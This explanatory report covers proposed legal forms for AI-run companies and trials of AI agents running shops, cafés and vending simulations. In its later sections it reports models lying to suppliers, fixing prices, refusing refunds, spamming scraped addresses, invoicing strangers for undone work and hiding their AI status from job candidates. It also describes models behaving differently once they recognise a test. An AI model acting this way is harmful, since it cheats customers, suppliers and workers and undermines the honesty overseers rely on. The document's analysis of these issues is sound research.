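Because it can be difficult to prove what an AI agent knew, the draft also presumes that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and the consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. An AIC therefore couldn't easily defend itself against a fraud claim by arguing that software has no intentions.

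### The case for Delaware's plan and the case against

Nay, who founded the AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail because people can already build autonomous businesses. They would rather give such a business a legal form, so that its conduct leaves records and anyone it harms can sue it. If the United States does not offer one, they expect these businesses to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

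This is a good argument for giving responsible businesses clear rules, but it is less convincing when applied to irresponsible ones. Someone who wants to run an anonymous company is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The draft would not change ordinary LLC law, so that person could still use Bayern's techniques.

Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, argues that AI agents are already making transactions for which no one is clearly accountable. He cites the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which he said was giving agents access to stock-trading platforms. But if one of those agents harmed a customer, Morgan Stanley would be the obvious defendant, so the example shows that AI agents are entering business but not that they need a new type of company.

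Ana could already let an AI agent run an ordinary LLC, so she would need a reason to accept the AIC's extra rules. Zeberkiewicz says the incentive is the liability shield, which could mean the trial mostly attracts businesses that expect to need one. When asked whether an AIC might run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded the point but said he didn't think a company would do that in the real world.

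The state also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new entity form would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". LoPucki had predicted that governments competing for such income would be slow to restrict companies controlled by software. Stan adds that the plan's two public advocates are the official who would run it and the founder of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework.

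TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the shield too generous and poorly justified. On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan's safety assessments and the industry's role in it. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives.

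The public would have trouble judging the trial for itself. An AIC's certificate of formation is public and names its member and purpose, but the records that participants give regulators are exempt from Delaware's public-records law. Officials may share those records with other agencies. They must also publish a final report, but it comes only after the last test ends. If an AIC cheated its suppliers in the first month, the state might know long before other suppliers did.

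As of 19 November, the draft had not been introduced in Delaware's legislature (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. To pass, it will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, because it imposes an annual tax of $1,000 on each AIC.

### Argentina's non-human companies

Argentine law doesn't currently allow a company without people, as El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains. A company's members can be other companies, but human beings have to represent those companies. Milei's bill would replace legislation in force since 1972. He presented it in an article written with help from Federico Sturzenegger, his minister of deregulation, and PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) summarises that article. AI agents or robots would operate the new "non-human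 corporation", which could have human shareholders but wouldn't need them. Shareholders would have limited liability and could choose which law governed the company's internal affairs. The company would have to disclose its ultimate beneficial owners.

The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), opens with a more traditional definition, under which a company exists when "one or more persons" agree to contribute to a business and share in its profits and losses. The two descriptions are compatible if the person can be another company. But that company also needs an owner, and if the chain of owners never reaches a human being, there is no beneficial owner to disclose. An authority could treat the missing name as a violation, which would make Argentina's disclosure rule much like other countries', or accept that nobody owns the company, which would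 legalise the strong form of the second link.

Milei argues mainly that AI systems making their own judgments in unpredictable conditions cannot operate without limited liability. He cites *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which a federal court in California found in 2023 that a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) could be treated as a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so anyone who joined one might be risking their savings.

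Milei's argument supports giving these organisations a legal form, but not removing their human owners. Limited liability protects shareholders' personal assets, such as their houses and savings, and a company with no human shareholders has no one who needs that protection.

He also compares the reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company, and calls limited liability the legal innovation that made the Industrial Revolution possible. But Britain, where that revolution began, did not make limited liability generally available until 1855, decades after its cotton mills had mechanised. Limited liability probably did help later industries raise money from strangers. Those strangers were people deciding where to risk their savings, however, so this history provides little evidence about companies with no human investors.

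Harari's objection made the bill famous abroad. In Argentina, FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026), a joint paper by civil-society groups, calls the company law "the vehicle that erases the trail". The paper is mainly about a property bill that the groups see as a covert repeal of the country's land law, so they seem more concerned about hidden ownership than AI. Milei's disclosure rule is meant to prevent hidden ownership, but Sharman's experiments with company-formation firms suggest that such rules work only when somebody checks the names.

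On 24 June, Sturzenegger defended the bill before senators, telling them there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). LoPucki and Harari do give a reason: prison cannot deter software. The minister would have a better case if such companies had a record of operating safely, and Delaware's trial is at least designed to produce one.

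The committee was due to continue its debate the following week, and the full Senate does not appear to have voted since. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, would also provide for automated companies and DAOs. But that bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, includes "human responsibility" in its title and covers how beneficial owners are identified.

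### How the two designs differ

| | Delaware's draft | Argentina's bill, as Milei describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One member, which must be a company or other organisation during the trial | Shareholders, who need not be human |
| Manager | An AI agent that the member appoints | AI agents or robots |
| Required human | A representative of the member and a contact for regulators | None as shareholder or manager |
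| Liability | The company pays; the member may also have to pay in cases of inadequate capital, fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business outside the stated purpose | Limited liability for shareholders |
| Transparency | A public certificate names the member, but records given to regulators are confidential | The company discloses its beneficial owners |
| Off-switch | The member, the Secretary of State or a court can dissolve the company | The government can seize the company's assets or dissolve it |

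The most important difference is whether anyone other than the government can dismiss the AI manager. In Delaware the member can, even if its representative rarely pays attention, but in an Argentine company with no human shareholders, perhaps nobody could. The AI system would then control the company's property almost as if it were a legal person, though it would not be one. The government would have to notice a problem and act on it, whereas an owner who was losing money would have a reason to step in much sooner.

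## Can an AI-run company be held to account?

Courts can order an AI-run company to pay damages and fines, and governments can dissolve it, as they can with any other company. Courts can't imprison its manager if the manager is software. How much that matters depends on whether the company, or a human behind it, has enough money to lose.

### How the law disciplines an ordinary company

Suppose Ana runs her drone company herself and saves money by skipping the safety inspections that the law requires. One of the drones then hits a truck. The truck's owner can sue for damages to cover his loss. A regulator can fine the company, and could have done so even if the drone had hit nothing. In a serious case, a court can dissolve the company and have its property sold to pay its debts. If Ana knew about the missed inspections, prosecutors may also be able to charge her personally and send her to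 prison.

Damages, fines and dissolution fall on the company, so they work in much the same way if an AI agent has replaced Ana. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes this as the law's usual method, which is to trace what an AI system does back to a legal person and, through that person, to human beings.

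Only a human who did something wrong can be sent to prison. People can't easily avoid this by giving up their titles. Australia's Corporations Act, for example, counts anyone who participates in a corporation's decisions as an officer, which could include somebody who secretly gave the software its orders. But if the software decided by itself to skip the inspections, there may be nobody to charge.

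### When breaking the law pays

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected fine is larger than the profit from the offence. The expected fine is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose an offence earns $10 million, the fine is $30 million and regulators catch 20% of offenders. The expected fine is 0.2 × $30 million, or $6 million, so the company expects to gain $4 million. If offenders who were caught also had to hand back the $10 million, the expected loss would be $8 million, which is still less than the profit. To make the offence unprofitable with a fine alone, the government would have to raise the fine above $50 million or catch more than a third of offenders.

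Now suppose the company has only $1 million left when it is fined, because it has already paid its profits to its owner. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is 0.2 × $1 million, or $0.2 million. Raising the fine to $300 million wouldn't change that. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. This works only if the company pays out the money in time. If it still had the $10 million, it would have $11 million to lose and an expected loss of $2.2 million. Courts can also order an owner to return money taken out to cheat creditors, but only if someone can find the money.

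Everything so far applies equally whether a person or an AI agent runs the company, but Hoel and Aguirre argue that the possibility of prison separates the two cases. They call a company run by machines, with no accountable human in control, an "M-corp", short for machine corporation. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarises their argument that an M-corp can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while the people running a competitor also have to consider that someone might go to prison.

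Suppose a human manager would earn a $1 million bonus from the offence. There is a 20% chance that regulators catch the company. If they do, there is a 50% chance that she goes to prison, which she would pay $20 million to avoid. Her expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $2 million. This is twice her bonus, so she refuses to commit the offence, although the company would have profited. Emptying the company's bank account would not keep her out of prison.

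The threat of prison deters the manager in this example partly because she receives only a tenth of the profit but would serve the whole sentence. An owner-manager who kept all $10 million would go ahead at the same odds. The manager would also go ahead if only one in twenty managers of caught companies went to prison, because her expected loss would fall to $0.2 million.

The lower figure may be closer to reality for large companies. American prosecutors sent hardly any senior bankers to prison after the 2008 financial crisis, and banks run by people continue to break the same rules. In August 2026, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency fined the Swiss bank UBS $125 million for failing to adequately monitor its customers' foreign-exchange transactions. The agency had already fined UBS $14.5 million in 2018 for failures in its money-laundering controls (Mattera, 2026, *The Trump Administration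 Discovers Money Laundering*). Both times, it deducted what UBS paid other agencies in related cases, which was $48 million in 2026. The first fine evidently didn't prevent a second offence, though this doesn't prove that UBS had decided the fines were worth paying.

Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, makes a similar complaint about AI companies run by people, and wants executives to face personal legal consequences when they knowingly endanger the public. An M-corp therefore escapes a penalty that prosecutors seldom impose on big companies anyway, but this is still an advantage because managers may fear prison even if few are sent there.

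The calculation also assumes that the manager cares only about money. Developers can train an AI system to refuse to break the law, however profitable the crime, and if the training worked, it would restrain the system more reliably than a small chance of prison restrains a person. But whoever sets up the company chooses the AI system, and someone who wanted to profit from crime would look for one that didn't refuse.

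### Companies that multiply

Hoel and Aguirre also worry about how many of these companies there could be. In their scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises DAOs, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group challenges the regulators in court, moves what assets it can to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. Hoel and Aguirre write that M-corps look "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". Markovic compares the scenario to a Sybil attack in computer security, in which one party uses many fake identities, except that here each identity is a real company with the right to sue.

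One reply, which Milei also made to Harari, is that governments can close AI-run companies. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) concludes from this that the off-switch problem is "already solved" for them.

That is right in principle, but in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario only the Marshall Islands government can dissolve the companies, and the people the companies harm live elsewhere. A regulator in Texas could stop a company from trading there but would need foreign help to dissolve it. Even then, dissolving one company achieves little if another company using the same software has already taken over its business.

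Seizing property is a better answer. If Ana's company owned a warehouse in Texas, the warehouse would stay there whichever company held the title, and a Texas court could order its seizure. Courts can also freeze bank accounts before a trial and reverse transfers that were meant to cheat creditors. The scenario is therefore most plausible for businesses whose wealth is money or data. Many of those still need a bank, and banks are supposed to check who their customers are.

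Regulators can also pursue the people behind an unregistered organisation such as Ooki DAO. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026), a proposal for identifying people, companies and machines, treats such an organisation as software attached to the people who control it. Those people may be held responsible for it where the law allows. This approach fails if the chain of control never leads to a human, and the proposal would bar such a system from operating.

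People already hide behind layers of companies, including in the Marshall Islands. *Marshall Islands considers ‘expelling’ Russian ships on registry* (2022), from the Pacific news service PINA, reported that complex ownership schemes for yachts were under scrutiny. AI would mainly make hiding this way cheaper, since copies of an AI agent could do most of the work of the lawyers, accountants and nominee directors. That would also leave fewer people who might go to the police.

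### How would prosecutors prove intent?

Many crimes require proof that the offender knew or intended something. To convict a company of such a crime, American prosecutors usually have to show what its employees intended. They read emails and persuade some employees to testify against others.

An M-corp may have no employees. Hoel and Aguirre argue that the evidence of its intent would be in its reasoning logs, the text an AI system produces while working out what to do. They argue that these logs could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read, which researchers call neuralese.

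The number of documents is probably the smaller problem. Prosecutors already use software to search huge collections of emails, and an AI system could search the logs for them. A readable log might be better evidence than prosecutors get in an ordinary case, since human managers don't write down everything they think. Neuralese, which is AI reasoning in a form people can't read, is a more serious problem because searching is useless if nobody can understand the results. A company could also delete its logs, and even a readable log may not give the real reason for a decision.

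Legislators can make prosecution easier by reducing what prosecutors have to prove. Delaware's draft presumes that an AI manager intended its acts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a type of AI-run company called an A-corp. Anything an AI agent did in an A-corp's name would count as the company's own act, so the company couldn't escape blame by arguing that the agent had exceeded its authority.

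Someone suing for damages often doesn't need to prove intent. The truck's owner would normally have to show only that the company had been careless. In California, a law in force since January 2026 also stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. These rules would help the truck's owner win, but he would still collect nothing from a company with no money.

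### Many companies, one AI model

Claudio Zucca uses an economic model, summarised on Legal Theory Blog, to study who bears the cost when an AI entity can't pay for the harm it causes. He treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability over a separate pool of assets. He works out when owners and developers would still take efficient care, which means spending more on safety as long as each extra dollar prevents at least a dollar of harm. The drone figures below are illustrations and don't come from his paper.

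Suppose Ana's business has grown to 100 drones and $1 million in cash, and one drone hits a truck and causes $200,000 in damage. If one company owns everything, it can pay the full amount. But if Ana has put each drone in a separate company with $10,000, the truck's owner can collect only $10,000, even though the business as a whole has just as much money. Both arrangements would satisfy a law requiring every company to hold at least $10,000, which is why Zucca thinks capital requirements for each company become ineffective when a business can split itself up.

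Ana could get most of the benefit with far fewer than 100 companies. If she formed 20, each with five drones and $50,000, the truck's owner would be left $150,000 short, compared with $190,000 if every drone had its own company. Zucca likewise finds that entities with a few units each preserve most of the liability shield.

A New York taxi owner did much the same thing without AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a cab alleged that its owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone didn't make the owner personally liable, though it suggested that the companies might be liable as a group. Each company needed its own accounts and tax returns. AI agents could prepare those for very little money, so an owner could afford to split a business into many more companies.

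Insurance would solve much of this problem if accidents were independent of one another. Suppose thousands of companies own a total of 100,000 drones, and each drone has a 1% chance per year of causing a $200,000 accident. Insurers can expect about 1,000 accidents and $200 million in claims a year, and the total will almost never differ from that by more than about 10%.

But if all the drones use the same AI model, a single defect could make them all fail at once. A 1% chance each year of 100,000 accidents also averages $200 million in claims per year, but there would be no claims in most years and $20 billion in about one year out of 100. Insurers that had set aside $200 million could pay only 1% of that year's claims.

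Ana can't repair a defect in a model she only rents, so Zucca argues that the developer's incentive to fix it is decisive. Under current liability rules, he finds, the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in its model. He compares this to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. A lender that has sold the risk has less reason to check whether its borrowers can repay. After the 2008 crisis, American and European regulators generally required somebody on the selling side to keep at least 5% of the risk.

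In this comparison, the AI developer is the lender, and the victims are like investors with senior claims, who lose money only after the other parties' capital runs out. But the truck's owner never agreed to take any risk, whereas an investor can refuse to buy a risky claim or insist on a lower price.

An AI developer that kept only 5% of the risk would have far too little financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose the shared defect has a 1-in-500 chance per year of making all 100,000 drones fail and causing $20 billion in harm, which averages $40 million a year. The drone companies hold $10,000 per drone, so they can pay $1 billion. That leaves $19 billion unpaid, or an average of $38 million a year. A developer that bore 5% of this would lose an average of $1.9 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to spend $5 million a year on a test that eliminated the defect.

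If the test cost $30 million a year, running it would still be worthwhile for society, but the developer would do so only if it bore at least 79% of the unpaid loss. Zucca therefore concludes that efficient care requires developers to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using their models can't pay. He argues that a developer must bear the full harm if outsiders can't observe its safety work, presumably because customers couldn't then recognise a safer model and pay more for it.

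A developer also needs the money to pay. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. The drone disaster is rarer than that, so a developer under the same rule might not have to hold any capital against it. If the developer was worth $100 million, the defect would cost it an average of only $200,000 a year, even if the law made it liable for everything. Zucca finds that such rules can leave the prevention of rare, shared failures "almost entirely unrewarded".

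He still thinks limited liability for AI entities could be compatible with efficient care. Courts would have to add up the liability of all entities under common control, which would let the truck's owner claim against Ana's whole $1 million. Developers would have to be liable for defects in their models and hold capital to pay for them. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for AI regulation, also argues in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* that liability should fall mainly on developers.

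Developers have another reason to be careful, since a developer whose model caused a $20 billion disaster would lose most of its customers. But it can't lose more than the whole business is worth, so this doesn't fully solve the problem either. A ban on AI personhood wouldn't fully solve it, because thousands of ordinary companies with human owners could all use the same defective model, and their owners would have the same limited liability.

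### Who else could the victim sue?

If the company can't pay, the truck's owner can look for a person or a richer company behind it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that courts can already hold owners responsible for a company's debts if the owners used it for fraud or injustice, which is called "piercing the corporate veil". The law also treats a program's mistake as the mistake of the person or company using it. He thinks existing law can handle the near-term gaps if lawmakers require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and money set aside for accidents.

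Chesterman objects more strongly to making an AI system itself a legal person. This could give manufacturers the same excuse not to pay that Europe's proposed electronic persons could have given them. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a critique of one proposal for AI personhood, warns that the proposal would give developers a reason to release more autonomous systems, because a more capable system would better shield its developer from liability.

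One argument for AI personhood is that it could improve accountability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems. One such problem is an AI system with no owner to hold responsible. Giving it legal status could let courts sanction the system itself, but a fine would achieve nothing unless the system had property to lose.

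Even if nobody runs the company using an AI model, prosecutors could charge the people who run the model's developer. Baker (2026) argues in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* that existing laws are sufficient and that executives should face a serious risk of prison if they let dangerous models operate out of control. A drunk driver likewise commits a crime by taking the risk, even if he never meant to hit anyone. Baker does not expect President Trump's Justice Department to bring such cases. They would also be hard to win if someone else had removed the safeguards from a model that the developer released responsibly.

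The founder might still be held to account. Limited liability wouldn't protect Ana if she had launched the software knowing it would break the law, and she could go to prison even after withdrawing from the company. But the dying millionaire in LoPucki's example might die before his company harmed anyone. If he had left it with no human owner, and the developer was not at fault, the victim could collect only what the company still had.

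## How well do AI systems run businesses today?

AI agents can run an office vending machine at a profit, but in public trials they have lost money running a shop, a café and more than a dozen new online businesses. They would have to perform much better for the scenario's first step to happen, because owners would have to leave decisions to an agent for months or years.

Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, an AI safety company that has models run businesses, first in simulations and then with real money. Andon Labs has a commercial interest in the results, because in September 2026 it began offering outsiders Pion, its software for running autonomous companies. But it has also published many results that could put customers off Pion.

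### Anthropic's vending machines

In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model chose the stock and set the prices. People working for Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

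Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

*Project Vend: Phase two* describes how Anthropic then gave Claudius newer models and better tools, including software for tracking customers and stock, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely stopped. The agents still made legal mistakes, and customers still tried to manipulate them. The agents considered one deal that would have broken a 1958 US law against trading onion futures.

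Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so the results don't show which change made the shop profitable. The shop's customers were also mostly Anthropic staff, who wanted the experiment to be interesting but had no reason to ruin it. By contrast, when the Wall Street Journal hosted a similar machine, its reporters persuaded the agent to give away the entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

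Still, AI systems improved quickly. Andon Labs believes that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine profitably, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026).

### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and chose the staff. Luna watches the shop through security cameras and gives instructions by email and phone.

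People do all the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. Andon Labs is the attendants' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgment alone.

The shop has made sales but no profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relates that an SFGate reporter visited in September and found no other customers. Screens in the shop showed that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, and the revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. If the shop kept losing $40,000 every five months, it would run out of money in about April of the following year, with two years left on its lease. The early losses probably include one-off costs such as fitting out the shop, so the money may last longer.

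Luna has made some mistakes that a person in the room would hardly make. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. Another mistake is in the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist, and that he sometimes ignored its instructions to avoid leaving customers unattended. He also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

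In August, newspapers reported that Luna had fired an employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so Andon Labs told it to search its records for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

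Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. But *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When told that the staff couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the AI model alone cost at least as much as the café took in.

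Nobody ran an identical shop or café with a human manager, so it's hard to say how much of the loss the agents caused. Rent in Cow Hollow is high, and many gift shops run by people also fail. But Andon Market struggled to find customers even though newspapers and television stations covered its opening, which is publicity most new shops don't get.

### Starting a business from nothing

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a harder test that Andon Labs began on 30 November 2026 with three of the newest models. Each model devised and started five businesses, and each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting. No human could help. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

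All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the results for each one, which add up as follows.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least. The ranking is flawed, because an agent that did nothing would have beaten every model. Claude's businesses, which included printed funeral programmes and a service called Santa Picked Up, did find some customers. Three days is also very little time to build a business, and a person who had lost $203 by then might reasonably carry on.

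Agents with fewer rules behaved much worse. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue and costs of nearly $3,200, mostly for running the models. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them advertisements. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Several other agents were idle most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

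Starting with an existing product didn't help an agent much either. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which an agent had 24 hours to expand a working iPhone app. It made several good changes to the app's code but couldn't find a way to reach customers. It spent about $100 of its $350, raised the number of users from 61 to 66 and earned nothing.

### How the Vending-Bench simulations work

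Researchers can use simulations to watch each model run the same business for a year. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email and has goods delivered to a storeroom. It then stocks the machine and sets prices. The simulation calculates sales from the prices, weather, season and day of the week.

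The machine's site costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

Early models couldn't keep this up. While Andon Labs was building the first version in late 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat a human player. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these scores for the current version as of September 2026, along with what the company saw the models do.

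| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

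These balances leave out the fees for using the AI model, which are $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After subtracting those fees and the $500 they started with, Astra made $14,205 and Sol made nearly the same, $13,824. Both fees are tiny compared with a manager's salary, so agents could be worth using in businesses too small to pay a human manager.

Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times what GPT-6 Astra, the best model so far, ended up with. The record has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though a single new model could easily break the trend in either direction.

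A newer and more capable model doesn't always do better. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, came only 12th in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it recognised the test and recalled details from the research paper about it. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real vending machine. Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret for the same reason, because a model might be more honest when it recognises a test.

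### Price-fixing and lies

Andon Labs also runs a version called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email one another. In one game, each agent paid $1.50 for a drink, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them charge less than $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

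Undercutting the others by one cent could nearly triple a machine's profit. Suppose three machines each charge $2.15 and share 300 customers equally. Each sells 100 drinks at a profit of 65 cents per drink and makes $65. If one machine cuts its price to $2.14 and every customer switches to it, it sells 300 drinks at a profit of 64 cents each and makes $192.

Agreeing on prices with a competitor is a crime in the United States, and human managers have gone to prison for it. Claude Opus 5 did it in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and always decided against it. An earlier model, Fable 5, fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

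Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one such case, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

Dishonesty can therefore increase profits, at least when simulated suppliers don't check what they're told. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But GPT-6 Astra holds the record and never lied, so a model can do well without cheating. The instructions also matter, because they tell the agent that only its bank balance counts. A careful owner could tell it to obey the law as well.

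Similar behaviour has appeared outside simulations. Qwen's invoices went to real people. When Luna was hiring for Andon Market, it judged that saying it was an AI system would put some candidates off, so it didn't tell them, according to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*.

### How much do ordinary companies delegate?

There are few good figures on this. Surveys usually measure whether a company uses AI, which reveals little about who makes the decisions. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of AI agents in at least one part of the business. That figure would include organisations whose agents only sort invoices as well as those whose agents decide which suppliers to drop.

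Very small companies may delegate the most to AI. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes entrepreneurs who use agents to answer sales emails and monitor their finances. These agents do work that founders would otherwise hire people to do, but the founders still seem to decide what their companies sell and how they spend their money.

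A few companies have announced AI executives or directors. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, claimed to have put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. VITAL had no legal seat, but the human directors said they wouldn't make an investment that it advised against. The Chinese games company NetDragon named a program called Tang Yu chief executive of a subsidiary in 2022, while people continued to run the parent company. In 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI would have a vote on its board, though the human directors could outvote it.

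An AI system's title is a worse guide to its authority than what it can do without approval and who can reverse its decisions. Luna can order stock and set prices by itself, so it has more power than Tang Yu appears to have had, but less than its publicity implies. Andon Market advertises itself as San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and lists Luna as the owner, and Luna repeated the claim in an interview with Sherwood News. The claim can't be true in law, because an AI system can't own a shop. Andon Labs holds the lease, employs the staff and could cancel the card at any time.

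Accounts also differ on how independently Luna works day to day. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, reports that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and refers the harder ones to "the Board", meaning people at Andon Labs. SFGate's reporter thought that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision. Both accounts could be partly right if Luna orders greeting cards freely but needs people to act on anything that involves a contract or a job.

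### From a small shop to a large company

AI managers may do better in an established company than they did in these trials. Most of the agents failed at finding customers, as many human founders do. A supermarket chain already has customers, suppliers and years of sales records. An agent that decided how much milk to send to each branch would face a problem much closer to Vending-Bench than to starting a business, and people could check its results against last year's.

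In other ways, small trials are too easy. A vending machine's manager learns within days if a price is too high. The managers of a car company may approve a factory that won't open for four years, and they will have spent the money before they learn whether they were right. They also have to deal with unions, regulators and rival executives, and no single number measures how well they are doing. An agent that can lose track of its own attendance policy in a shop with a handful of staff isn't ready to keep thousands of contracts consistent. Mistakes would also cost more in a large company, where ordering too many candles for 2,000 branches instead of one shop could use up a year's profit.

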